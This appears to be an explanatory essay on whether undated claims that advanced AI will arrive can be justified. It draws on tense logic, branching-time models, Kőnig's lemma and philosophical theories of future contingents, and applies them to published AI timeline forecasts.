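# Whether "advanced AI may arrive some day" can be justified when the date is unknown

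## What is being claimed and what would make it justified

Researchers, executives and officials often say that advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, will arrive eventually or may arrive some day, but decline to say when. The puzzle behind these undated claims goes back to Aristotle, who asked whether, if two people disagree about a sea battle tomorrow, one of them is already right today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* traces the argument from Aristotle through medieval theology to modern logic. Since the 1950s, logicians have analyzed it formally, using a logic of tenses and a model of time as a tree with one past and many possible futures.

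The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, gave a good example of an undated claim in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published on 27 January 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, had described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI appears in 2027. Several newspapers later implied that the group had been confident of that year and had now backed down. The group replied that it had never been confident of any year. It said it had believed in April 2025, and still believed, that "AGI and superintelligence (ASI) will eventually be built and might be built soon", that people should therefore prepare for an early arrival, and that "we certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is close to advanced AI in the sense above, though the group uses a stricter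 working definition, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Superintelligence is far more capable than that.

"Will eventually be built" rules out the possibility that AGI is never built. "Might be built soon" expresses only a possibility and adds a loose deadline, since "soon" has to end at some point even if nobody specifies when. The date is missing because the group doesn't know it. Its members are confident that AGI will arrive in some year, but not that it will arrive in any particular year, just as people are often confident that a bus will come without being sure when. The same post gives each forecaster's median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened: December 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Eli Lifland.

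The advice to prepare depends on the claim that AGI might be built soon, and hardly at all on the claim that it will eventually be built. Nobody would need to hurry if AGI were certain to come, but not before 2150. But preparing could make sense if AGI might come in three years, even for someone who suspected that it would never come.

### Tensed and tenseless deadlines

A deadline can be relative to when someone states it or fixed to a calendar date. "Within ten years" means by 2036 when someone says it in 2026, but by 2040 when someone says it in 2030. "By 2036" means the same thing whenever someone says it. Philosophers call "within ten years" tensed and "by 2036" tenseless.

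Forecasters switch between these forms, usually without causing confusion at the time. In 2021 Lifland roughly shared Holden Karnofsky's view, quoted by the AI Futures Project, that there was a better than 10% chance of transformative AI "within 15 years (by 2036)". (Transformative AI is Karnofsky's term for AI whose effects would rival those of the Industrial Revolution.) The two phrases gave the same deadline in 2021. Counted from 2026, "within 15 years" means by 2041, while 2036 is ten years away.

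Reported speech makes this worse. Kokotajlo and colleagues begin by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI "within the next 5 years". The deadline is April 2030 if the five years start when the scenario came out, on 3 April 2025, and somewhat earlier if they start when the executives spoke. A reader who sees the sentence in December 2026 and takes it at face value will put the deadline at the end of 2031.

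Recording when the claim was made solves this problem. *Truth-Conditions, Truth-Bearers and the New B-Theory of Time* (Torre 2009) examines two ways of stating, without tense, what it takes for a tensed sentence to be true. On the date theory, "advanced AI will arrive", said in 2026, is true if advanced AI arrives later than that date. On the token-reflexive theory, it is true if advanced AI arrives later than that utterance. Either theory works for forecasting, as long as the date of the claim was recorded. A forecast that gives only a year is also slightly vague. When the AI Futures Project compiled its members' old forecasts, it often had no record of which part of a year they had meant, so it plotted "2030" as the middle of 2030.

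"Eventually" and "some day" are also tensed. They mean at some time later than now, with no latest date. Once advanced AI has arrived, it is no longer true that its first arrival lies ahead, whereas "advanced AI arrives by 2036", if true, stays true.

### Symbols for "will", "was" and "may"

The New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior (1914–69) founded tense logic with an address in Wellington on 27 August 1954. According to Øhrstrøm's *Highlights in the Development of Tense-Logic* (2023), Prior had spent years studying whether God's knowledge of the future leaves people free, and wanted a notation exact enough to test the possible answers. He was partly inspired by a footnote in which the philosopher John Findlay remarked that the ordinary conventions of tense already contained nearly everything needed for a formal calculus.

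Prior treated a tense as an operator, a phrase that goes in front of a whole sentence to make a new sentence. Let p stand for "advanced AI arrives".

- Fp: it will at some time be the case that p. This is "advanced AI will arrive", with no date.
- Pp: it was at some time the case that p.
- F(x)p: in x time units it will be the case that p. With years as the unit, F(9)p, said in 2026, puts the arrival in 2035. P(x)p counts backwards in the same way.
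- ◇p: it is possible that p, in the sense that p is still open as things stand.
- □p: it is settled that p, so that no course of events still open leaves p out.

These operators can be combined, so "advanced AI may arrive some day" becomes ◇Fp and "advanced AI is bound to arrive some day" becomes □Fp. The plain "will", Fp, seems to be stronger than ◇Fp and weaker than □Fp, and philosophers disagree about what could make it true while the future is undecided.

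Prior knew that one can define tenses using dates, so that Fp is true at a time if p is true at some later time. But he thought tenses were more basic than dates, because "'now' is not the name of a date". The word keeps its meaning from one day to the next while the date it refers to changes. *Transient Truths*, a book about propositions whose truth changes with time, opens with Prior's admission that he forgot the date half the time, "yet even in this perpetual dateless haze one somehow communicates". Forecasters need not decide whether tenses or dates are more basic, but they do need to distinguish Fp from F(9)p, since a person can have good grounds for the first and none for the second.

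### A tree with four histories

The terms "open" and "settled" need a model of possible futures to apply to. Saul Kripke, then 17, proposed one in a letter to Prior dated 3 September 1958. If the future is undetermined, Kripke wrote, there are several possibilities for the next moment and several more after each of those, so time takes the form "not of a linear sequence, but of a 'tree'". Prior worked out the details over the following decade.

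The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) describes a version of the tree in which each point is a moment, a state of the whole world at an instant. A history is an ordered series of moments that makes up one complete possible course of events. Histories share moments up to some point, then branch and never rejoin, so every moment has exactly one past. This rule concerns what happens, regardless of what anyone knows. A detective may have three theories about last night, but the night happened in only one way. ◇ therefore stands here for historical possibility, meaning that something happens on at least one history still open. English "may" can also express epistemic possibility, meaning that some body of knowledge does not rule something out.

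A small tree can represent the possible histories of advanced AI. The present is 2026. In 2027 development either continues or stops. If it continues, advanced AI arrives in either 2028 (history 1) or 2035 (history 2). If it stops, advanced AI either arrives in 2060, after someone resumes the work (history 3), or never arrives (history 4).

| History | Development in 2027 | Advanced AI arrives | "It will arrive some day", said in 2026 | "It will arrive by 2036" |
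|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | continues | 2028 | true | true |
| 2 | continues | 2035 | true | true |
| 3 | stops | 2060 | true | false |
| 4 | stops | never | false | false |

The years are invented and the branches carry no probabilities, though the fork in 2027 is less artificial. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also urged the industry to pause or slow down. Within ten months, the group had gone from "might be built soon" to a conditional forecast for a named year, though for a milestone short of superintelligence. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all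 white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which would be earlier than anything in this tree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a view that Lifland (2026) disputes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

*AI 2027* also has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote from roughly the same premises. They described the whole as "one of many possible futures". A reader who takes either ending for a dated prediction has mistaken one possible course of events for the full range of possibilities.

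What a speaker can say depends on where in the tree the speaker stands. In 2026 all four histories are open. ◇Fp holds, because advanced AI arrives on at least one of them, and □Fp fails because of history 4. That makes "advanced AI will arrive" a future contingent, a statement about the future that is neither inevitable nor impossible when someone makes it. Suppose that 2027 comes and development continues. Only histories 1 and 2 are left, and the arrival is now settled while its date is still open. A well-informed speaker at that moment could repeat the AI Futures Project's words, that AGI will eventually come and that nobody can confidently name the year, and be reporting exactly how things stand. Suppose instead that development stops. Arrival by 2036 is now out of the question, and yet "it may arrive some day" survives untouched, on the strength of history 3 alone. Prior recommended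 a habit that suits such cases. On hearing that something was possible, one should ask ["When was it possible?"](),

 a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a paper of 1960.

The deadline in "within ten years" moves with the date on which the claim is made. On history 3, a speaker who says every year from 2026 that advanced AI will arrive within ten years is wrong the first 24 times and right from 2050. The claim "by 2036" has a fixed deadline and is wrong on history 3 whenever it is made.

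Comparing 2035 on history 2 with 2035 on history 3 requires an idealization, a single calendar that runs across branches of the tree that no longer affect each other. The logicians Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu relied on this assumption in their own work, but wrote, "We use it, but we don't trust it." Their worry comes from relativity theory, and it probably doesn't matter for forecasts in whole years.

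### True, justified, useful

Someone who hears that advanced AI may arrive some day can ask three questions, whose answers can differ: whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is justified in making it, and whether it tells the hearer anything useful.

Whether a prediction is justified is a separate question from whether it comes true. Suppose a man tosses a coin in 2026 and announces on that basis that advanced AI will arrive in 2028. If history 1 unfolds, his prediction is right, but he wasn't justified in making it. Suppose a woman studies the evidence carefully and concludes that advanced AI will come eventually. If history 4 unfolds, she was wrong, even though her conclusion was justified. The same gap arises in logic. On some theories, no claim about an undecided future is true when someone makes it. Defenders of these theories must then explain why people are entitled to make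 such claims at all, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as the "assertion problem".

The justification a speaker needs depends on the wording of the claim. For "may arrive some day", read as historical possibility, the speaker needs good reason to think that history 1, 2 or 3 is open. For "will eventually arrive", the speaker needs reason to think that history 4 will not happen, though not that it is already closed. "By 2036" also requires reasons against history 3, and "in 2028" requires reasons against everything except history 1. The AI Futures Project said "will eventually", which is a much stronger claim than "may". Its post lists that as a belief and offers no argument for it. This is reasonable in a post meant to correct the newspapers, but it leaves the strongest clause in the statement unsupported there.

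Safer claims tend to be less useful. "May arrive some day" is the safest of these claims, but it tells a government deciding whether to build a power station for the 2030s almost nothing, because it is equally true whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2060. It can still inform someone who thought advanced AI was impossible. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and wrote theirs out in detail partly so that people could check years later who had been right. Because the scenario was so specific, they had to add a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, that their medians were somewhat later, and that they did not know exactly when AGI would come.

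## What leaving out the date does to the claim

Leaving the date out of a prediction that advanced AI will arrive always makes the prediction weaker, meaning that it is true whenever the dated prediction is true, and in some further cases too. But the effect differs between "may" and "is bound to". If advanced AI may arrive some day, then there is some year in which it may arrive. But it could be bound to arrive some day even if there is no deadline by which it is bound to arrive.

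The table shows whether each of five claims is true on the four-history tree in 2026, in 2027 if development has continued, and in 2027 if it has stopped.

| Advanced AI ... | In 2026 | In 2027, if development continues | In 2027, if development stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| may arrive in 2035 | true | true | false |
| may arrive by 2040 | true | true | false |
| may arrive some day | true | true | true |
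| will arrive some day | true on histories 1–3, false on 4 | true | true on history 3, false on 4 |
| is bound to arrive some day | false | true | false |

"May arrive some day" is the weakest of the five claims, because it follows from each of the other four. "May arrive in 2035" entails "may arrive by 2040", which entails "may arrive some day". "Is bound to arrive some day" entails "will arrive some day", which also entails "may arrive some day".

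Neither "may arrive by 2040" nor "will arrive some day" implies the other. In 2026 advanced AI may arrive by 2040, even if history 4 unfolds and it never does. If development stops and history 3 unfolds, advanced AI will arrive some day, but from 2027 on it can no longer arrive by 2040. This is why the AI Futures Project needed two clauses, "will eventually be built" and "might be built soon".

### Later deadlines

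If advanced AI arrives by 2035 on a history, it also arrives by 2040 on that history. A later deadline can therefore only add to the set of histories on which the prediction comes true. "May" requires at least one open history to be in that set, and "is bound to" requires every open history to be in it. If the smaller set meets either condition, so does the larger one, so the claim with the earlier deadline always entails the claim with the later one. The reverse entailment fails because on some trees advanced AI first arrives between the two deadlines, say in 2038. (The four-history tree has no arrivals between 2036 and 2059, so on that tree "by 2036" and "by 2059" are true on the same histories.) "Some day" is weaker than any deadline because it is true on every history where advanced AI arrives, whatever the date.

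Claims about particular years have no such order. "Will arrive in 2028" and "will arrive in 2035" cannot both be true, because advanced AI can arrive for the first time only once, but in 2026 it is true both that it may arrive in 2028 and that it may arrive in 2035.

Moving the deadline later weakens the claim that advanced AI may arrive but strengthens its denial. "It cannot arrive by 2040" is a stronger claim than "it cannot arrive by 2035", and "it cannot ever arrive" is stronger than either. Someone can therefore reject every deadline that any forecaster has proposed and still accept that advanced AI may arrive some day. The undated claim is easy to defend partly because a skeptic who denies it needs a reason that rules out arrival, however late, in every future that is still possible.

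### For "may", the order makes no difference

"There is a date on which advanced AI may arrive" means the same as "it may be that there is a date on which advanced AI arrives". The order makes no difference here, although changing the order of quantifiers (phrases such as "there is a" and "for every") often changes what a sentence means. For example, everyone in an office has a birthday, but there needn't be a day that is everyone's birthday.

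"There is a date on which advanced AI may arrive" and "It may be that there is a date on which advanced AI arrives" are equivalent, because each is true exactly when advanced AI arrives at some date on some open history. Suppose the first is true and the date is 2035. Then advanced AI arrives in 2035 on some open history, so the second is true as well. Now suppose the second is true. Then advanced AI arrives in a particular year on some open history, and that year is a date on which it may arrive, so the first is true.

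Goranko and Zanardo (2006), in *From linear to branching-time temporal logics*, go further and drop the histories. In their semantics, "may happen some day" is true at a moment if and only if the event happens at some later moment in the tree, whichever history that later moment lies on.

It would therefore be inconsistent to say that advanced AI may arrive some day but that there is no year in which it might. A speaker who declines to name a year is admitting to not knowing which years are open, which is perfectly reasonable. (The equivalence fails if "may" means that the probability exceeds some threshold, because many small yearly chances can add up to a large one.)

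### For "is bound to", it does

If development continues in 2027, it is settled that advanced AI will arrive but not when, because it arrives in 2028 on history 1 and in 2035 on history 2.

It is settled, though, that advanced AI will arrive by 2035, the later of the two dates. In any tree with finitely many histories, the latest arrival date sets a deadline in the same way. But a tree that forks every year without end has infinitely many histories, so there may be no latest arrival date.

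Kőnig's lemma, which the mathematician Dénes Kőnig published in 1927, covers many of these trees. Under the lemma, a tree contains an endless path if it has infinitely many points and each point has only finitely many immediate successors. A popular illustration is that if humanity never dies out, somebody alive today has an endless line of descendants.

Applying the lemma to the arrival of advanced AI requires three assumptions: time moves in discrete steps, here of one year; each moment has finitely many immediate successors; and if a path through the tree can be followed from moment to moment, the whole path is a history, meaning a possible course of events. Under these assumptions, if advanced AI arrives on every history, there is a number n such that it arrives on every history within n years. The proof is by contradiction.

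1. If no n works, then for every n there is a history on which advanced AI arrives more than n years from now.
2. Call a moment a waiting moment if advanced AI has not arrived by then. By step 1, there are waiting moments one year from now, two years from now, and so on without limit, so there are infinitely many of them.
3. All the later waiting moments lie at or beyond one of the present moment's immediate successors. There are only finitely many successors, so at least one of them has infinitely many waiting moments beyond it. It must itself be a waiting moment, since advanced AI doesn't un-arrive. Move to it.
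4. That moment is in the same position as the present was in step 3, so the same reasoning picks out a waiting moment one year later, then another, and so on for ever.
5. These moments form an endless path on which advanced AI never arrives. Since every path counts as a history, there is a history on which it never arrives. But it arrives on every history, so the supposition in step 1 was false.

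If time moves in discrete steps, counting the steps from the present also gives all the histories a common calendar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when time is continuous, there are infinitely many ways to match up the moments of two separate histories.

The proof shows that a deadline exists but gives no way to work out what it is. It could be 12 years or 12 million. So even if the three assumptions hold, knowing that advanced AI is bound to arrive may not help anyone plan for it.

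### Trees without a deadline

The conclusion can fail when any of the assumptions does. Suppose the present moment has infinitely many immediate successors, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If successor n occurs, history doesn't fork again and advanced AI arrives n years from now. Advanced AI then arrives on every history, so it is bound to arrive. But no deadline holds for every history, because for any number of years, some history takes longer. Step 3 of the proof fails here because there are infinitely many waiting moments in total but only finitely many on each branch, so no successor has infinitely many beyond it.

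In this tree, the deadline is missing for only a year. Once 2027 comes, one of the branches has occurred, which settles the exact date of arrival.

Infinite branching is plausible, because if any physical quantity can vary continuously, the world could be in infinitely many states a year from now. *On the Expressive Power of the Normal Form for Branching-Time Temporal Logics* (2022), a paper on logics that computer scientists use to describe computations, repeats a standard observation that these logics cannot distinguish trees with infinite branching from trees with finite branching. Together with Kőnig's lemma, this implies that no formula of these logics means "there is some deadline by which this is bound to happen", although one can write a formula for any particular deadline.

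Guaranteeing a common deadline also requires discrete time. Suppose 2027 contains a two-way fork halfway through the year, another halfway through the remaining time, and so on without end. Advanced AI arrives n years after a history turns off at the nth fork, and on 1 January 2028 in the one history that never turns off. Every history then has an arrival date, but there is no common deadline, even though every fork has only two branches and every path counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Prior thought logics of discrete time were useful "in limited fields of discourse", and gave the workings of a digital computer as an example. Forecasts in whole years seem to be another, but they qualify only if a year's events can unfold in finitely many ways.

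The remaining assumption is that every path counts as a history. Suppose advanced AI either arrives next year or doesn't, and if it doesn't, the same two possibilities are open the year after, and so on. This tree has one path for each year of arrival and one on which advanced AI never arrives. If that last path is not a possible history, advanced AI arrives on every history that remains, so it is bound to arrive. But every moment on the excluded path is still possible, because advanced AI could arrive a year later. So there is no deadline, and there never will be one as long as advanced AI has not arrived.

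Logicians call this a bundled tree, which is a tree together with a set of admissible histories, the bundle, such that every moment lies on at least one of them. Goranko and Zanardo draw a tree of this shape and call the missing path "emergent", because it is not in the bundle but each of its initial stretches belongs to a history that is. Removing the path does not change whether "may arrive some day" or "may arrive in 2035" is true, since both depend only on which moments are in the tree, but it changes "is bound to arrive some day" from false to true.

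### Is it legitimate to remove a path?

Computer scientists routinely remove paths. Goranko and Zanardo mention that someone checking a program may want to ignore runs that violate a fairness condition, such as a run in which one task waits forever while the computer serves the others. The logician Johan van Benthem defends the practice more generally, arguing that people always consider a set of histories for some purpose and have no reason to include irrelevant ones.

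Whether the real future could have this structure is more controversial. In 1979 Hirokazu Nishimura gave an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, of two claims that seem reasonable together:

- Inevitably, if there is life on earth today, then either this is its last day or its last day will come.
- No day has to be the last: whenever there is life on earth, it could survive into the following day.

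If time is discrete and every path counts as a history, the claim that life's last day will come contradicts the claim that life can always continue for one more day. If life can always continue for another day, there is a path on which it continues forever and the last day never comes. In a bundled tree that excludes this path, both claims are true. The claims that advanced AI is bound to come and that another year may always pass without it have the same structure.

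Belnap, Perloff and Xu object that no property could "justify treating some maximal chains as real possibilities and others as not". If each step along a path is possible, they see nothing that could make the whole path impossible. Logicians have expressed this principle as an infinite family of axioms for "limit closure". *Supplement to Temporal Logic* (Goranko and Rumberg 2024) describes a system that Reynolds proposed in 2003. It covers bundled trees as it stands, and adding these axioms extends it to ordinary trees. For the arrival of advanced AI, the simplest of the axioms amounts to the claim that if it is always possible to wait longer, then it is possible to wait for ever.

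Nishimura's example is less persuasive than it looks. The usual reason for thinking that life on earth must end is that the Sun is aging, which sets a limit of some billions of years. At that limit, the second claim is false. Concrete reasons for thinking that advanced AI is bound to arrive would probably set a limit too. If researchers were certain to succeed once computers reached a given speed, and computers were certain to reach it by 2070, there would be a deadline. Nishimura's pair of claims requires a reason that rules out endless delay without ruling out any finite delay, and it is hard to think of one. Showing that endless delay has probability zero isn't quite enough, because an outcome with probability zero can still be possible. A fair coin tossed forever has probability zero of landing tails every time, but no toss makes that sequence impossible.

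Bundles arise naturally when a model leaves out detail. Take the tree with infinitely many branches in 2026, and suppose an observer records only whether advanced AI has arrived by the end of each year. The possible records form the bundled tree above. No history would produce a record of "not yet" for ever, so there is a good reason to leave that path out. But the points in this tree are states of the observer's record, not moments. In 2027 the date is already settled, though the observer still doesn't know it. This is a good defense of using bundles to model ignorance, but not of using them to model what is open.

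So a speaker who says that advanced AI is bound to arrive but has no deadline must reject one of the three assumptions. Rejecting the second, that each moment has finitely many successors, seems easiest to justify. The speaker could also avoid the problem by weakening "is bound to" to "will" or "very probably will".

### How engineers read "eventually"

Engineers who write specifications for computer systems distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as the system granting every request. In linear temporal logic, the most common language for such specifications, "eventually" means the same as Prior's F except that it includes the present. It puts no limit on the wait, so a system that took a thousand years to grant a request would still satisfy the specification.

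Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi write in *From Liveness to Promptness* that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps", for some k they have not specified, and often would not accept a system whose waits had no bound. Designers leave k out because it may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, change when the system does, or be so large that including it would make the specification unmanageable.

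This shorthand is sometimes safe. If a system has a finite number of states and is certain to reach some state of a given kind, it does so within as many steps as it has states. If it took longer, it would pass through some state twice before reaching the goal. It could then repeat that loop forever, so it wouldn't have been certain to reach the goal. This argument is closely related to the one from Kőnig's lemma, but it also gives an explicit limit on the number of steps.

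But Kupferman and colleagues give a three-state example in which the shorthand fails. A machine starts in a state where its lamp is on, and it can stay there for any number of steps, or for ever. If it leaves, it spends one step in a second state with the lamp off, then moves to a third state, where the lamp stays on. On every run, the lamp is eventually on for good. Yet no number k is large enough to guarantee that this happens within k steps on every run, because the machine can stay in the first state for more than k steps before the lamp goes off.

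Kőnig's lemma doesn't supply a bound here, even though every state has at most two successors and every run counts, because whether the lamp is on for good depends on what happens afterwards. The proof would produce the run on which the machine never leaves its first state, but the lamp is on for good from the start of that run, so there is no contradiction. Similarly, "advanced AI arrives" describes what has happened by a given moment, whereas "AI overtakes people for good" also depends on whether people ever catch up again. Even on a tree that meets all three assumptions, it could be settled that AI will overtake people for good without any deadline for it.

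Kupferman and colleagues added an operator, "prompt eventually", that lets designers ask for a bound without choosing one. A system satisfies a specification containing it if one number k works for every run, meaning that each run satisfies the specification when "prompt eventually" is replaced by "within k steps". On a single run, the operator adds nothing to ordinary "eventually", because an event that happens at all happens after some finite wait. Similarly, "arrives some day" and "arrives by some date" are the same claim about any single history.

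Their method for designing such systems also avoids searching for k. It colors the steps of each run in alternating blocks of green and red, and requires every awaited event to happen by the end of the next block or immediately after it. If the controller has n states and every block ends, no block is longer than n + 1 steps, again because a longer one would contain a loop. No wait therefore exceeds 2n + 2 steps.

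Whether people who hear that advanced AI "will come eventually" also add an unstated bound is an open question. Kupferman and colleagues' observation about designers may not apply to people reading the news, who are not choosing whether to accept a system and have no reason to think about worst cases. Researchers could test this by asking people whether the prediction would count as correct if advanced AI arrived in 2100, in 2500 or in the year 10,000. If many said no to the later dates, they would be hearing the undated claim as one with a deadline. They might also be hearing different deadlines. Two people could then agree that advanced AI will come eventually without noticing that one expects it in their lifetime and the other within a thousand years.

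## Whether claims about an undecided future are true or false now

If someone says in 2026 that advanced AI will arrive by 2040, the prediction turns out right on histories 1 and 2 of the four-history tree and wrong on histories 3 and 4. Some philosophers think the prediction is already either true or false in 2026, some think it is neither, and some think it is false even if advanced AI does arrive by 2040. But on nearly all of their theories, "advanced AI may arrive some day" is true in 2026 as long as advanced AI arrives on at least one open history.

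The disagreement about "will" comes from an old argument for fatalism, the view that whatever will happen is already settled. The theories differ over which step of the argument, if any, is wrong.

### The argument for fatalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Prior's version of the argument, which uses five principles. The symbol → means "if ... then", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or", while x and y are numbers of years.

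- P1: F(y)p → P(x)F(x)F(y)p. If something will happen, then it was already going to happen.
- P2: □(P(x)F(x)p → p). It is settled that if something was going to be the case by now, it is the case now.
- P3: P(x)p → □P(x)p. Whatever was the case is now settled, since nobody can change the past.
- P4: (□(p → q) ∧ □p) → □q. If p is settled, and it is settled that q holds if p does, then q is settled.
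- P5: F(x)p ∨ F(x)¬p. At any given future time, either p will hold or it will not.

Let a stand for "advanced AI has arrived". Once a is true, it stays true, so "advanced AI will arrive by 2040", said in 2026, amounts to F(14)a, which means that a will be true in 14 years.

1. Suppose that F(14)a is true in 2026. By P1, it was already the case in 2025 that advanced AI would arrive by 2040.
2. That is a fact about 2025, so by P3 it is settled.
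3. By P2, it is settled that if this was going to be so, it is so.
4. By P4, it is therefore settled that advanced AI will arrive by 2040.
5. Now suppose instead that advanced AI will not have arrived by 2040. The same reasoning shows that this is settled.
6. By P5, one of the two suppositions is true. So either it is settled that advanced AI will arrive by 2040, or it is settled that it won't.

The argument applies equally to any event and any date, so if it is sound, there are no future contingents. Its conclusion is false on the four-history tree, where it is not yet settled in 2026 whether advanced AI will arrive by 2040. Anyone who thinks the world has more than one possible future must therefore reject at least one of the five principles.

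Prior's version of fatalism uses P3 to treat what was going to happen as part of the fixed past, and so reaches the claim that "if advanced AI will arrive, its arrival is settled". It does not confuse this claim with the trivial one that "it is settled that if advanced AI will arrive, it will arrive".

Medieval logicians worried about a theological form of the argument. If God knew in the past what a person would do, and nobody can change the past, then the person seems unable to do anything else. Around 1380 the English logician Richard of Lavenham listed four responses: accept the conclusion, or deny one of the claims now labelled P1, P5 and P3. The modern theories still fit this list.

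### Diodorus on what is possible

Diodorus Cronus, who lived a generation after Aristotle, accepted a conclusion of this kind. According to Epictetus, Diodorus argued that three claims cannot all be true: every truth about the past is necessary, nothing impossible follows from something possible, and some things are possible even though they are not true and never will be. He kept the first two, rejected the third, and defined the possible as "that which either is or will be true". The steps of this "Master Argument" are lost, though they were probably close to those above.

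On this definition, "advanced AI may arrive" means that it has arrived or will arrive. Adding "some day" makes no difference. "It is possible that advanced AI will arrive" becomes "it will arrive, or it will be the case that it will arrive", which means only that it will arrive. So ◇Fp is equivalent to Fp, and a speaker who says "may" instead of "will" out of caution is still making the same claim. If history 4 unfolds, advanced AI was never possible, however close researchers came. Because it can arrive for the first time in only one year, no more than one year of arrival was ever possible.

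Diodorus's definition, under which the only possible future is the one that happens, makes precautions senseless. An engineer who prevents an accident by closing a valve would have to conclude that the accident had been impossible, since it never happened. The definition is useful mainly as a warning of how much meaning "may" loses when possibility is restricted in this way.

### A third truth value

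In the 1920s and 1930s the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz tried to avoid fatalism by giving future contingents a third truth value, "indeterminate", arguing that nothing yet makes them true or false. If a claim is indeterminate, so is its negation. The values rank from true, the highest, through indeterminate to false. "A or B" takes the higher value of its parts, and "A and B" takes the lower. "Advanced AI will arrive by 2040" and "advanced AI will not arrive by 2040" are both indeterminate in 2026, so the claim that one or the other will happen is indeterminate too. On this view P5 fails, which blocks the argument at step 6.

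But it seems certain in 2026 that advanced AI either will or won't have arrived by 2040. Prior saw in 1953 that no other set of tables would solve the problem, and in 2003 the philosopher John MacFarlane, in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, illustrated why with a sea battle and an eclipse. The same example works here. Suppose that "people will land on Mars by 2040" is also indeterminate, and compare two claims:

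- Advanced AI will arrive by 2040 or it won't.
- Advanced AI will arrive by 2040 or people won't land on Mars by then.

Any truth table must give the two claims the same truth value because their parts have the same truth values, even though only the second claim can turn out false.

A related defect of Łukasiewicz's "may" is that it can be true of a contradiction. He adopted Alfred Tarski's suggestion that "possibly p" means "if not p, then p". Under Łukasiewicz's rule for "if", this is true when p is true or indeterminate and false when p is false, so "advanced AI may arrive some day" is true in 2026, as it should be. But "advanced AI will have arrived by 2040 and will not have arrived by 2040" is also indeterminate, since both of its parts are, so this contradiction "may" come true as well.

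### Predictions that are false until the event is inevitable

Prior's own preference was a system that he named after the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In this system "will" means roughly "will inevitably":

> Fp is true at a moment if and only if every history through that moment contains a later moment at which p is true.

In 2026, "advanced AI will arrive by 2040" is false because it doesn't arrive by then in histories 3 and 4. "Advanced AI will not arrive by 2040" is also false, because it does arrive by then in histories 1 and 2. So P5 fails again, this time without a third truth value.

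P1 also fails. Suppose development continues in 2027. Advanced AI then arrives by 2040 on every open history, so the prediction becomes true. But it was false in 2026, so the arrival was not "already going to happen" then. Prior welcomed this result. He held that if something is the work of a free agent, ["it wasn't going to be the case until that agent decided that it was"](). The arrival of advanced AI fits this description fairly well, since on the tree it depends on whether people stop development in 2027.

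The main drawback of the Peircean system is that it has no ordinary "will". A person who says that it will be sunny in London tomorrow means more than that it might be sunny but less than that it is bound to be, and Peirceans have no way to say this.

On the view that "will" means "is bound to", if development continues in 2027, it is true that advanced AI will arrive some day, but false of every year that it will arrive in that year. This is because its arrival is then bound to happen, but not bound to happen in any particular year.

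Todd (2021), in *The Open Future*, accepts a similar result for lotteries. Suppose that one of three tickets is bound to win, but it is still open which one. Then it is true that there will be a winner, but false, for each ticket, that it will win. Todd concedes that this sounds odd and attributes the oddity to the open future.

### Todd's defense

Todd argues that all future contingents are false, but he does not want to build inevitability into the meaning of "will". On his account, "it will be that p" means that p happens on every available future. Which futures are available depends on the world, not on the meaning of "will". If one future is already the actual one, only that future is available, and "will" works as most people expect. Todd thinks that no future is already the actual one. He assumes that future things do not exist and that present facts and the laws of nature leave several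 courses of events open, and he argues that nothing could then make a prediction about an undetermined event true. All the open futures are therefore available, so a prediction of an event that happens on only some of them is false.

This seems to violate the law of excluded middle, under which either a claim or its negation is true. Todd replies that the negation of "advanced AI will arrive by 2040" is "it is not the case that advanced AI will arrive by 2040" (¬F(14)a), and that this is true in 2026. "Advanced AI will not arrive by 2040" (F(14)¬a) is a different, stronger claim.

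Most people don't hear a difference between "It is not the case that advanced AI will arrive by 2040" and "Advanced AI will not arrive by 2040". Todd explains this by comparing "will" with verbs such as "want". "I don't want to come" usually conveys "I want not to come" because listeners assume the speaker has a preference, although someone with no preference could truthfully say the first and not the second. Similarly, Todd says, people assume there is one actual future, which contains either an arrival by 2040 or the absence of one.

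MacFarlane, in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, points out that several philosophers who reject an actual future, himself included, still find it obvious that there either will or won't be a sea battle tomorrow. Their assumptions can't explain why this seems obvious. Todd partly answers this by saying that even philosophers who reject the ordinary picture of the future slip back into it when they stop doing philosophy.

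MacFarlane also argues that Todd's view is the Peircean view in different words. Todd and the supervaluationists, whose theory comes later in this section, both deny that there is an actual future. If "available" only reported what one believes about the future, they would agree on which futures are available, and supervaluationists would also have to call future contingents false. They don't, so "available" must have the same technical role as Prior's "every history". MacFarlane seems right about which claims the two views count as true or false. Todd's account of why people miss the difference between "won't" and "not: will" is new, but he and the Peirceans give the same answers about advanced AI.

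### Truth on a history

Prior also worked out a system inspired by the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, though he did not accept it himself. It asks whether a claim is true at a moment on a particular history:

Fp is true at a moment on a history if and only if p is true at some later moment on that history. ◇p is true at a moment on a history if and only if p is true at that moment on at least one history that passes through that moment.

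"Advanced AI will arrive by 2040" is then true in 2026 on histories 1 and 2 and false on histories 3 and 4. On each history the prediction either comes true or doesn't, so P5 and P1 both hold.

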